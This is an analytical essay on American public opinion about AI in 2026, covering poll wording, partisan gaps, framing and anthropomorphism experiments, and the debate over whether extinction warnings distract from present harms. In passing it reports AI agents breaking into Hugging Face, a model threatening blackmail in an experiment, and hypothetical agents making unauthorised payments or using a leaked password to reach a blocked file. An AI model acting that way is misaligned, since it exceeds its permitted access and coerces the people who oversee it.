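Much of the variation comes from the answers a poll offers. Politico asked people to choose between saying that AI is already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks, and saying that development should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Somebody who wanted slower development had to pick one of these or neither. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 22% did not know. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate answer, and it was more popular than stopping. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, about a third of people were unsure or did not answer, so the 55% was well ahead of the 13%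 who thought a slowdown would be bad.

Poll questions that state a trade-off are useful. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, while 9% were opposed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Neither question made people choose between safety and something they would personally miss, such as a cheaper product or a job at a data centre.

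### What wording changes and what it doesn't

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), Max Roser of Our World in Data compared five American surveys on general attitudes to AI, run between March and October 2026 by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. He used only surveys that recruit people at random, which would exclude YouGov's, because panels that anyone can join can give badly misleading results. In one poll of volunteers, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

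Offering a middle answer may make a large difference to poll results. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited (52%), more excited than concerned (9%), or equally both (37%). Quinnipiac's March poll asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle answer, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. The negative share is almost the same in both polls, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's. A middle option may therefore attract mainly people who would otherwise give a mildly positive answer. The two questions also differ in other ways, so to isolate the effect, a pollster would have to give the same question to two random groups and offer the middle answer to only one.

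All five surveys found more negative than positive views, but Roser's title overstates this. The balance of opinion can become positive when a question asks about AI in science and technology, or about its effect on the respondent, instead of its effect on society. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a survey from July, 45.4% agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% that it would make life worse. The ABC poll found that 57% thought AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad for them.

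In 2025 an Ipsos poll found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, while in a Pew survey concerned people outnumbered excited ones by five to one. The research company Second Raven examined this difference in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*. It put the Ipsos question to 500 adults, then used an AI interviewer to ask what they had been thinking about when they answered. Most had thought about their own lives, for instance whether ChatGPT saved them time. Of the people who considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

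Second Raven expects opinion of AI to worsen as more people think about society. That may happen, but the interviews can't show it, because people who already dislike AI may be more inclined to bring up jobs and surveillance when an interviewer asks them to explain their answer.

People also hold mixed views, which a question that allows only one answer would hide. In the Wisconsin survey, 69.5% expected AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones, so at least a fifth of the sample expected both.

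### Before and after the breach and the warnings

*What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists the lack of good tracking studies among the main gaps in the field. Pollsters can only tell whether an event changed opinion if they asked the same question before it.

Quinnipiac repeated its question about AI in daily life. The share answering "more harm than good" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). It was 53% in September, after the breach and the warnings, so the 11-point rise came before either event. Only about a third of that rise came from people moving away from "more good than harm", which fell from 38% to 34%, and the rest came from people who had previously had no opinion.

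Reuters and Ipsos also repeated a question, and the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since March. The September poll had a margin of error of three points, so the rise could easily be chance. Both polls came after the July breach, so comparing them can only test the effect of the September warnings. Lack of publicity is a poor explanation for such a small change, because 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

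Other evidence also points to an earlier change. A May survey by Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes. In Pew's surveys, the ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in June 2026, but Pew changed its wording during that period. The 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as an example, which may have sounded harmless.

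The warnings may still have had an effect, because a person can become much more afraid of extinction without changing their mind about whether AI will improve their daily life. A better test would be to ask the same question about human survival, in the same words, before July and after September. The 27% of voters who called extinction likely in early June shouldn't be compared with the 33% who saw a high risk of it in October, because the questions and samples were different.

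### Where AI ranks among other problems

Worry about AI has not made it a top political priority. Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026, before the breach. It found that 27% thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction was probable but did not name AI, so only about 2% did both.

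The poll doesn't show that these voters "don't care", despite the title of Jain's piece. Someone who can name only two issues may choose the ones they think a politician could help with, or the ones that will affect them this year. When people rate each problem separately, the results are very different. In March, Fox News (2026) found that 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, slightly below the shares for paying bills (70%) and gun violence (69%), and the same as for Iran getting a nuclear bomb.

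People worry a good deal about AI, as they do about many other things, but it is rarely their top concern. The 6% figure is probably more useful to a politician deciding what to campaign on. Neither poll can show whether AI rose up the list after September.

### Party differences

Democrats are generally more worried about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the subject. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, while 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of growing inequality. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The parties have long disagreed about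 inequality, which may explain why it divides them more than extinction does.

In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Most of that gap came from people who called the risk significant, who made up 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters. In both groups, 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

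Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Nearly all of those voters picked a party, but in AP-NORC's results, which allow for other views, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party and almost 2 in 10 trusted both equally.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, studied why AI had not divided voters more sharply. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one of three statements about AI and automation by a fictional politician. The optimistic one promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and worse conditions, and the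 balanced one combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition.

The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no clear effect on people's willingness to sign petitions. The optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention by 2.6 points, and both it and the balanced statement reduced willingness to sign any petition by about three points. The statements tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. For example, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic. Battiston and colleagues conclude that a party looking for a divisive issue has little to gain from AI.

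That conclusion needs more evidence before it is applied to 2026. The statements were about jobs, not extinction or agents, and they came from an invented politician. Voters now hear Trump call the warnings a hoax and Senator Bernie Sanders call for a ban on superintelligence, and people often take cues from politicians they already support. The effects on policy views had also disappeared about two months later, when Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again.

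Their survey is also unusual in measuring knowledge. Respondents chose among three explanations of how language models such as ChatGPT work, with a chance of a small payment for a correct answer. Only 24% of the control group correctly chose prediction techniques over fixed rules or a copy of the human brain, compared with about 33% expected from random guessing.

### Whether the public shares the experts' camps

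Many people worry about both extinction and present harms from AI, though these concerns belong to different camps. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, so at least 26% of adults gave both answers. We can't tell from these totals whether thinking about one concern makes people care less about the other.

The accelerationists have the least public support. Only 8% of respondents told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly, and 13% told Reuters and Ipsos that a slowdown would be bad. The 22% in the Politico poll who saw a very small risk or none might agree with Narayanan and Kapoor, but they might just as easily have given AI little thought.

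The public's views of AI companies don't divide the way experts' views do either. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Critics of corporate power share that distrust, but the public's distrust doesn't always extend to the companies' warnings. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

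The Associated Press interviewed some of the people in the AP-NORC poll. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job, and described self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody, and said "people relate to that."

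## How words and images about AI change attitudes

Experiments are better than polls at showing whether words and images change attitudes toward AI, because researchers choose at random who sees which ones. A poll cannot show whether *The Terminator* made people like Ron Theusch afraid of AI or whether people who are already afraid remember the film better. In the experiments on AI so far, the content of a message has usually mattered more than whether it makes AI sound human.

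### How an emphasis frame works

An emphasis frame changes an attitude in three steps. The frame brings a consideration to mind, and the reader accepts that it is relevant and then gives it more weight. Chong and Druckman's model of attitudes includes these weights.

When someone is deciding whether an AI agent should pay the household bills, a news story about an agent that made an unauthorised payment may remind them of a danger they knew about but had not thought of that day. If their own agent can only prepare payments for approval, they may then decide that the story doesn't apply to them, in which case the frame fails. If the agent can pay without asking, the danger will probably count for more in their decision.

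An article can also give readers facts they didn't know. Most experiments do not separate this effect from a change in how much weight readers give to facts they already knew.

### Competing frames and fading effects

In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but almost none on behaviour. The effects were small when people encountered competing frames.

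Competing frames weaken each other because each adds weight to a different consideration. In the earlier example, the attitude to the bill-paying agent was +0.9 when convenience had most of the weight, and −1.2 after an article about unauthorised payments. A second article, about the time the agent saves, might move the weights to 0.55 and 0.45, giving an attitude of −0.15, close to neutral. But opposing frames do not always cancel out. In experiments from 2007, Chong and Druckman found that the strength of an argument mattered more than how often people saw it.

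In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when days or weeks separate two opposing messages, most people give more weight to the later one because the effect of the first has faded. People who think carefully about the first message are more likely to keep the opinion they formed from it.

Framing may also have less effect once people have taken sides. *Framing Effects*, a research summary, describes a survey experiment that Bechtel and colleagues ran during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. The frames strengthened voters' existing party loyalties, regardless of which side the message favored. AI does not yet divide American parties as clearly, so messages about it may still have more influence on attitudes.

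Little is known about how long the effects of AI messages last, because most experiments measure them within minutes. Battiston and colleagues found effects on policy views that had disappeared about two months later, but they had shown people a single statement, whereas most people hear about AI repeatedly over months.

### Favourable and unfavourable messages

In March 2020, well before ChatGPT, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave a national sample of 1,936 American adults a definition of AI (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). Most groups also saw one or two extra sentences. The "social progress" sentence described AI as a way to make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. The "Pandora's box" sentence described it as a source of many dangers that could even end humanity. Participants then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers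 combined the answers into a support score from 0 to 4.

Support averaged 2.59 after the progress sentence and 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence, a small gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who saw neither sentence. People who saw both averaged 2.55.

The experiment also showed participants pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, real household robots, or the killer robots from *The Terminator* and an *Avengers* film. The pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but their effect depended on the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the progress sentence came with the voice assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, when the Pandora's box sentence came with the film robots. A frightening picture may matter mainly because it makes the meaning of a written warning obvious. The half-point gap is probably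 somewhat exaggerated, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups with only about 120 people in each.

In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 American adults for an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. One group read only a definition of AI. Two others also read a mock news article of just over 400 words, either favourable or unfavourable, about how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety and education. On a seven-point scale, the favourable article raised ratings of AI's future impact by 0.40 and the unfavourable one lowered them by 0.80. The unfavourable article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 and reduced general faith in science to solve problems by 0.22. The favourable article had no clear effect on either.

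The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not apply this rule to the group that read only the definition. Those who remained in the article groups may have been more patient or more interested in AI than that group. The comparison between the two articles is therefore more reliable than the comparison of either article with the definition alone.

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, found smaller effects in Germany. In their first experiment, 862 adults read an article about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. The article stressed either progress or risk. When it described the chatbot in neutral terms, the progress version raised trust by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The paper's coefficients imply that this advantage fell to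 roughly zero when the article described the chatbot as warm and empathetic or as precise and objective.

In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages and then chatted with a bot about devices that connect brains to computers. The article's frame had no reliable direct effect on their trust in the bot. The version that stressed progress caused less fear than the version that stressed risk, but this reduction in fear raised trust by only about 0.05 points. Careless answers may explain some of the weak results. About three-quarters of respondents gave the same answer to every question in more than one block, and the researchers had to relax their planned rule for excluding such people.

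Figures from published research can push opinion in opposite directions. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans for *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Some read that AI could cut energy use and emissions from buildings, and others read that AI in every Google search could use as much electricity as Ireland. On a scale from −100 to 100, the first text raised ratings of AI's environmental effect by 20.5 points and the second lowered them by 29.4. It made almost no difference whether the text cited a scientist or a news report.

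The table shows the gap between people who read favourable and unfavourable messages, as a share of the full width of each scale.

| Experiment | Length of message | Outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | One sentence | Support for AI | 4.5% |
| *Science Communication*, 2025 | About 400 words | AI's future impact | 20% |
| Silva Luna and colleagues, first experiment | Short article | Trust in AI, with neutral wording | 7% |
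| Brodeur and colleagues | One paragraph | AI's effect on the environment | 25% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | One paragraph | Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 5% |

People changed their views most on the exact subject they had just read about. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, the texts produced a gap in views five times as large on AI's environmental effect as on regulation. A campaigner who measured only beliefs could easily expect far more political support than the message would bring.

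The unfavourable text also lowered ratings of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, although it discussed only energy. The favourable text had no clear effect on those ratings. Brodeur and colleagues suggest the results differed because the unfavourable text dealt with AI in general and the favourable one with technology for buildings. Still, bad news about one use of AI may well affect what people think of other uses, including agents.

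None of these experiments can show whose opinion became more accurate. Brodeur and colleagues asked people how well informed they felt about AI and the environment, and those who had read either text rated themselves slightly lower than those who had read nothing. The readers may have learned that there was more to know.

### Describing AI as if it were human

Many critics think *anthropomorphic* language, a subtler kind of framing, matters too. It attributes human abilities or traits to nonhuman things. A journalist who writes that a model "wants" or "decides" something could make readers think it has a mind of its own, and perhaps that it could escape human control.

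In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 718 Americans who had no background in computer science. Each participant read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems such as Netflix's. The researchers edited the articles into two versions with the same substance. In the plain version, they replaced human verbs such as "thinks" with words such as "processes", and often rewrote sentences to describe people using AI as a tool. For example, where the human-like version of one article referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A reading test screened out people who had not paid attention.

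Before and after reading, participants rated statements about losing control of AI. They also read short accounts of harm involving AI and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible each was. The researchers compared the change in each group's answers using *Bayes factors*, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. A factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the results are seven times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it has an effect the researchers considered plausible. They treated factors below 3 as inconclusive.

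| Bayes factor in favour of no effect | Both technologies | Language models only | Recommendation systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 7.1 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Responsibility of the AI system | 7.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Responsibility of the user | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

When both technologies are combined, the results suggest that human-like wording has no meaningful effect on fear of losing control or on blame. For language models alone, the result on loss of control is inconclusive, which is unfortunate because today's agents are built around such models. Agreement with the statements about losing control fell by 0.29 points among people who read the human-like version and by 0.41 among those who read the plain one. The 0.12-point difference is in the direction critics would expect, but it could easily have arisen by chance.

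Agreement fell in every group because the statements changed. The first set included the mild claim that AI can influence people's opinions, and the second included the claim that people may be unable to turn off advanced AI. The two wordings can still be compared because both groups saw the same statements. The study did not focus on how the articles' subject affected agreement, but agreement fell by an average of 0.35 among people who read about language models and 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. The subject seems to have had about three times as much effect as the wording did in articles about language models.

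Another 97 people read unedited warnings about AI, including an account of an experiment in which a model threatened blackmail. Hou and colleagues wanted to check that a single reading could change opinions at all, and it did. Ratings of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, and confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32.

The study found no clear change in this group's fear of losing control, but its method could have hidden one. It compared the group's answers before and after reading, and the statements used after reading were harder to agree with. Agreement fell by only 0.14 in this group, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other four. The warnings may therefore have made people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been.

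The findings on blame also have limits. In every group, people on average held the user most responsible and the AI system least. But most of the examples involved someone relying on a wrong answer, such as a student who copied a mistake into homework, and none involved an agent taking an action that nobody had authorised.

What an AI system does can affect blame more clearly than the words used to describe it. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), either a person or an AI system received an instruction to make money and independently decided to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed the hacker more than the one that gave the instruction. They responded to how much freedom the hacker had, regardless of whether the hacker was human.

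### Definitions that calm people down

Hou and colleagues changed the wording throughout several pages, whereas the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends a single sentence defining AI as a computer program that finds patterns in large amounts of data but "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". FrameWorks is an American nonprofit that advises campaigners and other communicators, and it wants to build support for regulating AI in the public interest.

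In a pilot survey, 250 people answered questions about AI, read one of five similar definitions and answered the same questions again. Their understanding improved by FrameWorks' measure, and 21% said their understanding had changed. But there was no comparison group that read no definition, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

FrameWorks ran survey experiments with 7,867 adults, some of whom read no message. Two explanations of how people design, train and check AI systems lowered belief that AI doesn't need humans, one by about 4% and the other by about 6%. Metaphors helped in some cases. Describing AI as an "echo" of the interests of powerful people led to 6.5% more agreement that biased generative AI causes harm, while describing it as an echo of society's biases alone raised agreement by less than 2%.

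The finding most relevant to autonomy is that participants who had expected AI to take over seemed reassured when they learned that it was not conscious, and began to talk about it as something people could control. This finding comes from interviews and from focus groups with 36 people. FrameWorks counts this change as a success because it leaves more room to discuss bias and regulation.

But the definition does not justify the reassurance. An agent does not need to be conscious to spend money without permission, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they were conscious. People who stop worrying about a robot uprising may be right to do so, but they would be wrong to conclude that AI will do only what its operators want.

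The surveys are also dated. FrameWorks Institute researchers ran the experiments in 2022 and 2023 and scored agreement with "AI does not need human input" as a misconception. The statement is still false in the sense that people build AI systems and decide where to use them. But an agent can now work for hours without further instructions, and someone who agreed with the statement for that reason would understand agents better than their score indicated.

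FrameWorks recognises another drawback, that stressing that AI is a data process and unlike a human could make people think it is objective and free of errors. Silva Luna and colleagues' results partly support this concern. When their article stressed risk, describing the chatbot as precise and objective raised trust by 0.48 points compared with a neutral description.

### Does human-like language mislead people about agents?

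The main objection to describing AI in human-like language concerns responsibility. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people may blame an AI system for decisions that belong to the organisations behind it, and that companies could use this to avoid blame. A headline such as "AI agent decides to delete customer records" would leave out the company that gave the agent access to the records and did not require it to ask before deleting them. Readers may conclude that the agent was malicious, when a simple limit on its permissions would have prevented the loss.

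Describing an agent in human terms also leads people to expect human behaviour from it. An employee who apologises for a mistake will probably try not to repeat it, but an agent can produce the same apology and repeat the mistake in its next session. A manager who treats the apology as a sign of remorse may restore the agent's access too soon.

The case for human-like language is that it can help people predict what an agent will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals. A chess player can predict a computer opponent better by asking what it is trying to achieve than by working through its calculations, whether or not the computer has any experiences. Similarly, if an agent working on a report cannot open a file, someone who thinks of it as trying to finish the report will expect it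 to look for another way in, such as a password that a colleague left in a shared folder. That person has more reason to check for other ways in than someone who thinks of the agent as a program that finds patterns in data.

Plain language can also be inaccurate. One of Hou and colleagues' editing methods rewrote sentences so that AI was a tool people use rather than the one acting. This works well when a company uses a recommendation system to sell films. Applied to the Hugging Face breach, it would produce a sentence such as "people used AI agents to break into Hugging Face", which wrongly suggests that someone intended the break-in. Readers would mistake a failure of control for misuse and look for a culprit.

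The evidence does not settle the argument. Hou and colleagues found evidence against large immediate effects, at least for neutral articles about chatbots and recommendation systems, but they did not test stories about agents or repeated exposure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls for controlled and long-term research.

Writers can describe what an agent did without implying that it had a motive, though human-like language often combines the two. The agent can accurately be the subject of the sentence when no person chose the action, as in "the agent bought a non-refundable ticket". A second sentence can explain who gave it the card and whether it had to ask before buying. Verbs such as "wanted" and "tried" need more evidence, and are easiest to justify when the agent kept working towards the same result after someone blocked its first attempt.

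## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object to warnings about extinction mainly because of the attention they attract. The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces concern about immediate harms. It rests on the assumptions that people and institutions have limited attention, that stories about extinction use some of it up, and that AI's immediate harms get less concern, money or regulation as a result. Roytburg and Miller describe the feared outcome as "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with speculative future risks.

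Hardly anyone disputes that attention is limited, but people disagree about which topics lose attention when extinction gets more. A newspaper that runs a long article on superintelligence might drop one on biased hiring software, but it might equally drop one on house prices. The effect could also differ between people and institutions. A person can worry about both extinction and job losses, whereas a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose.

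### The argument and the replies

In June 2023, a month after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, Nature published an editorial against such warnings, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that fear of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop AI, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating AI companies. They also argued that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and shuts other communities out. Neither reason assumes that public attention is limited. If the editors are right, extinction warnings strengthen the companies even when people also think about present harms such as bias.

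In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, research director at DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender list harms that already occur, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by software that manages workers. They accuse corporate laboratories of using poor research to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their main example is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Joe Biden in 2023, which they call toothless. The example shows that the companies were treated leniently, but it does not show that Biden would have been stricter if nobody had mentioned extinction. Bender repeated the charge to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Two months later OpenAI's agents broke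 into Hugging Face, a real incident, though far less serious than extinction.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountable AI, explain how concern about extinction could take money from other causes. They criticize *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Suppose a funder counts a trillion future people and thinks a grant has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. On average, the grant would save a million lives, so the funder would choose it over one that is certain to save a hundred thousand people today. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that a funder who reasons this way can never treat present harms as comparably important. Most voters and legislators don't reason this way, so the argument applies mainly to a few large donors.

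The philosopher Huw Price first answered Nature in 2023, in *Nature and the machines*, and in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) he developed the reply into the general rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is at least a million times higher than that. To dismiss the danger, Nature's editors would have needed to be almost certain that such estimates were wrong, and Price thinks they could not have had the expertise for that.

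Price considers the objection that his rule would let anyone block anything by inventing a big enough disaster. He answers that experts' probability estimates for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Müller and Spielkamp would reply that these estimates are personal judgements, not based on any record of past cases. Price accepts that they are imprecise but points out that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to rely on either.

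He also asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk, since good regulation has to deal with both. But his rule only shows that extinction deserves attention. It can't show that this attention takes nothing away from work on present harms, and a person could accept the rule and still find that work on bias gets less funding as a result.

### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024: Study 1 with 3,000 Americans in February, Study 2 with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 with 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording their predictions in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

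Three groups in each study read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a second group's described its immediate harms, and a third group's described its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the tone would be similar across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Study 1 measured *capability* by asking how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised this question might mix up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood* (whether an outcome would occur within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 included all three measures.

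The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, on a five-point scale. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
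| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Distraction would make these ratings fall, but six of the seven rose. The exception is the 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in Study 2.

A *P value* is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect, so about one test in twenty will pass when there is no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 27 hypotheses for Study 2. If none of the 27 effects existed and the tests were independent, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one test passed. The adjusted P values correct for this, so the more tests researchers run, the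 stronger each result has to be to count as evidence.

After adjustment, the fall in impact just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, with a p-value of 0.051. That is practically the same strength of evidence as 0.049, so missing the threshold is a poor reason on its own to dismiss the result. A stronger reason is that Study 3, which had more people, found a small rise instead. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. However, the studies differed in ways that might matter. Study 3 had no British participants, and people rated every statement, whereas those in Study 2 rated only one of each type.

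The experiments make a large distraction effect on individuals unlikely, at least immediately after reading, but they can't rule out a small one. The evidence for the opposite effect is mixed. Capability ratings clearly rose in Study 1, but the smaller rise in Study 3 was no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

### What the experiments could not test

The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, goes beyond what the ratings show, because none of the three measures covers how worried people are or which problem they would deal with first. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and about equally significant if they happened. The similar significance ratings may partly reflect the scale, since someone who gives mass job losses an 8 out of 10 has almost no room left to rate extinction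 as thousands of times worse.

The experiments also didn't test whether news about extinction competes with news about present harms for readers' attention, as critics worry it does. Someone who reads an article about extinction may never get to one about wrongful arrests. In the experiments, the extinction headlines didn't replace any others, because the control group read no headlines. The questionnaire then asked everyone about immediate harms, which brought those harms to mind even for people who might not have thought of them otherwise. Five headlines also can't show what months of coverage might do.

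Even so, the study is the best evidence on individual opinion, but no one seems to have directly replicated it yet. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that the study counts against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, responded to the study by saying he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thinks people were also wrong to fear distraction in policy, where campaigners on safety and ethics have often benefited from each other's work.

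### Newsrooms, research and legislation

News coverage does not suggest that extinction has crowded out other harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination, and 7.2% covered existential risks. The researchers used a language model to sort the articles and could retrieve only about a quarter of those they wanted. Their totals count a front-page story the same as a short item on an inside page, and can't show whether coverage of bias dipped in the weeks after the extinction statement.

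Research on AI safety has grown much faster than research on AI ethics, but ethics research has grown too. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. The conferences also grew, so the share of papers on ethics rose only from 4.6% to 6.0%. Silva argues that safety now overshadows ethics and that this particularly damages work on racism. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract.

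However, little of this safety research is about catastrophe. Nearly three-quarters of the papers are about understanding how models work internally, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 deal with biological risks, dangerous capabilities, scheming, or keeping an uncooperative system under control. If safety has drawn researchers away from ethics, the arrival of language models that anyone could study may have contributed more than stories about extinction.

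Existential risk has attracted a great deal of money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, received over $600 million. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. These totals can't show whether any money moved from one cause to the other, because donors who give to prevent extinction might otherwise have given to a cause unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets.

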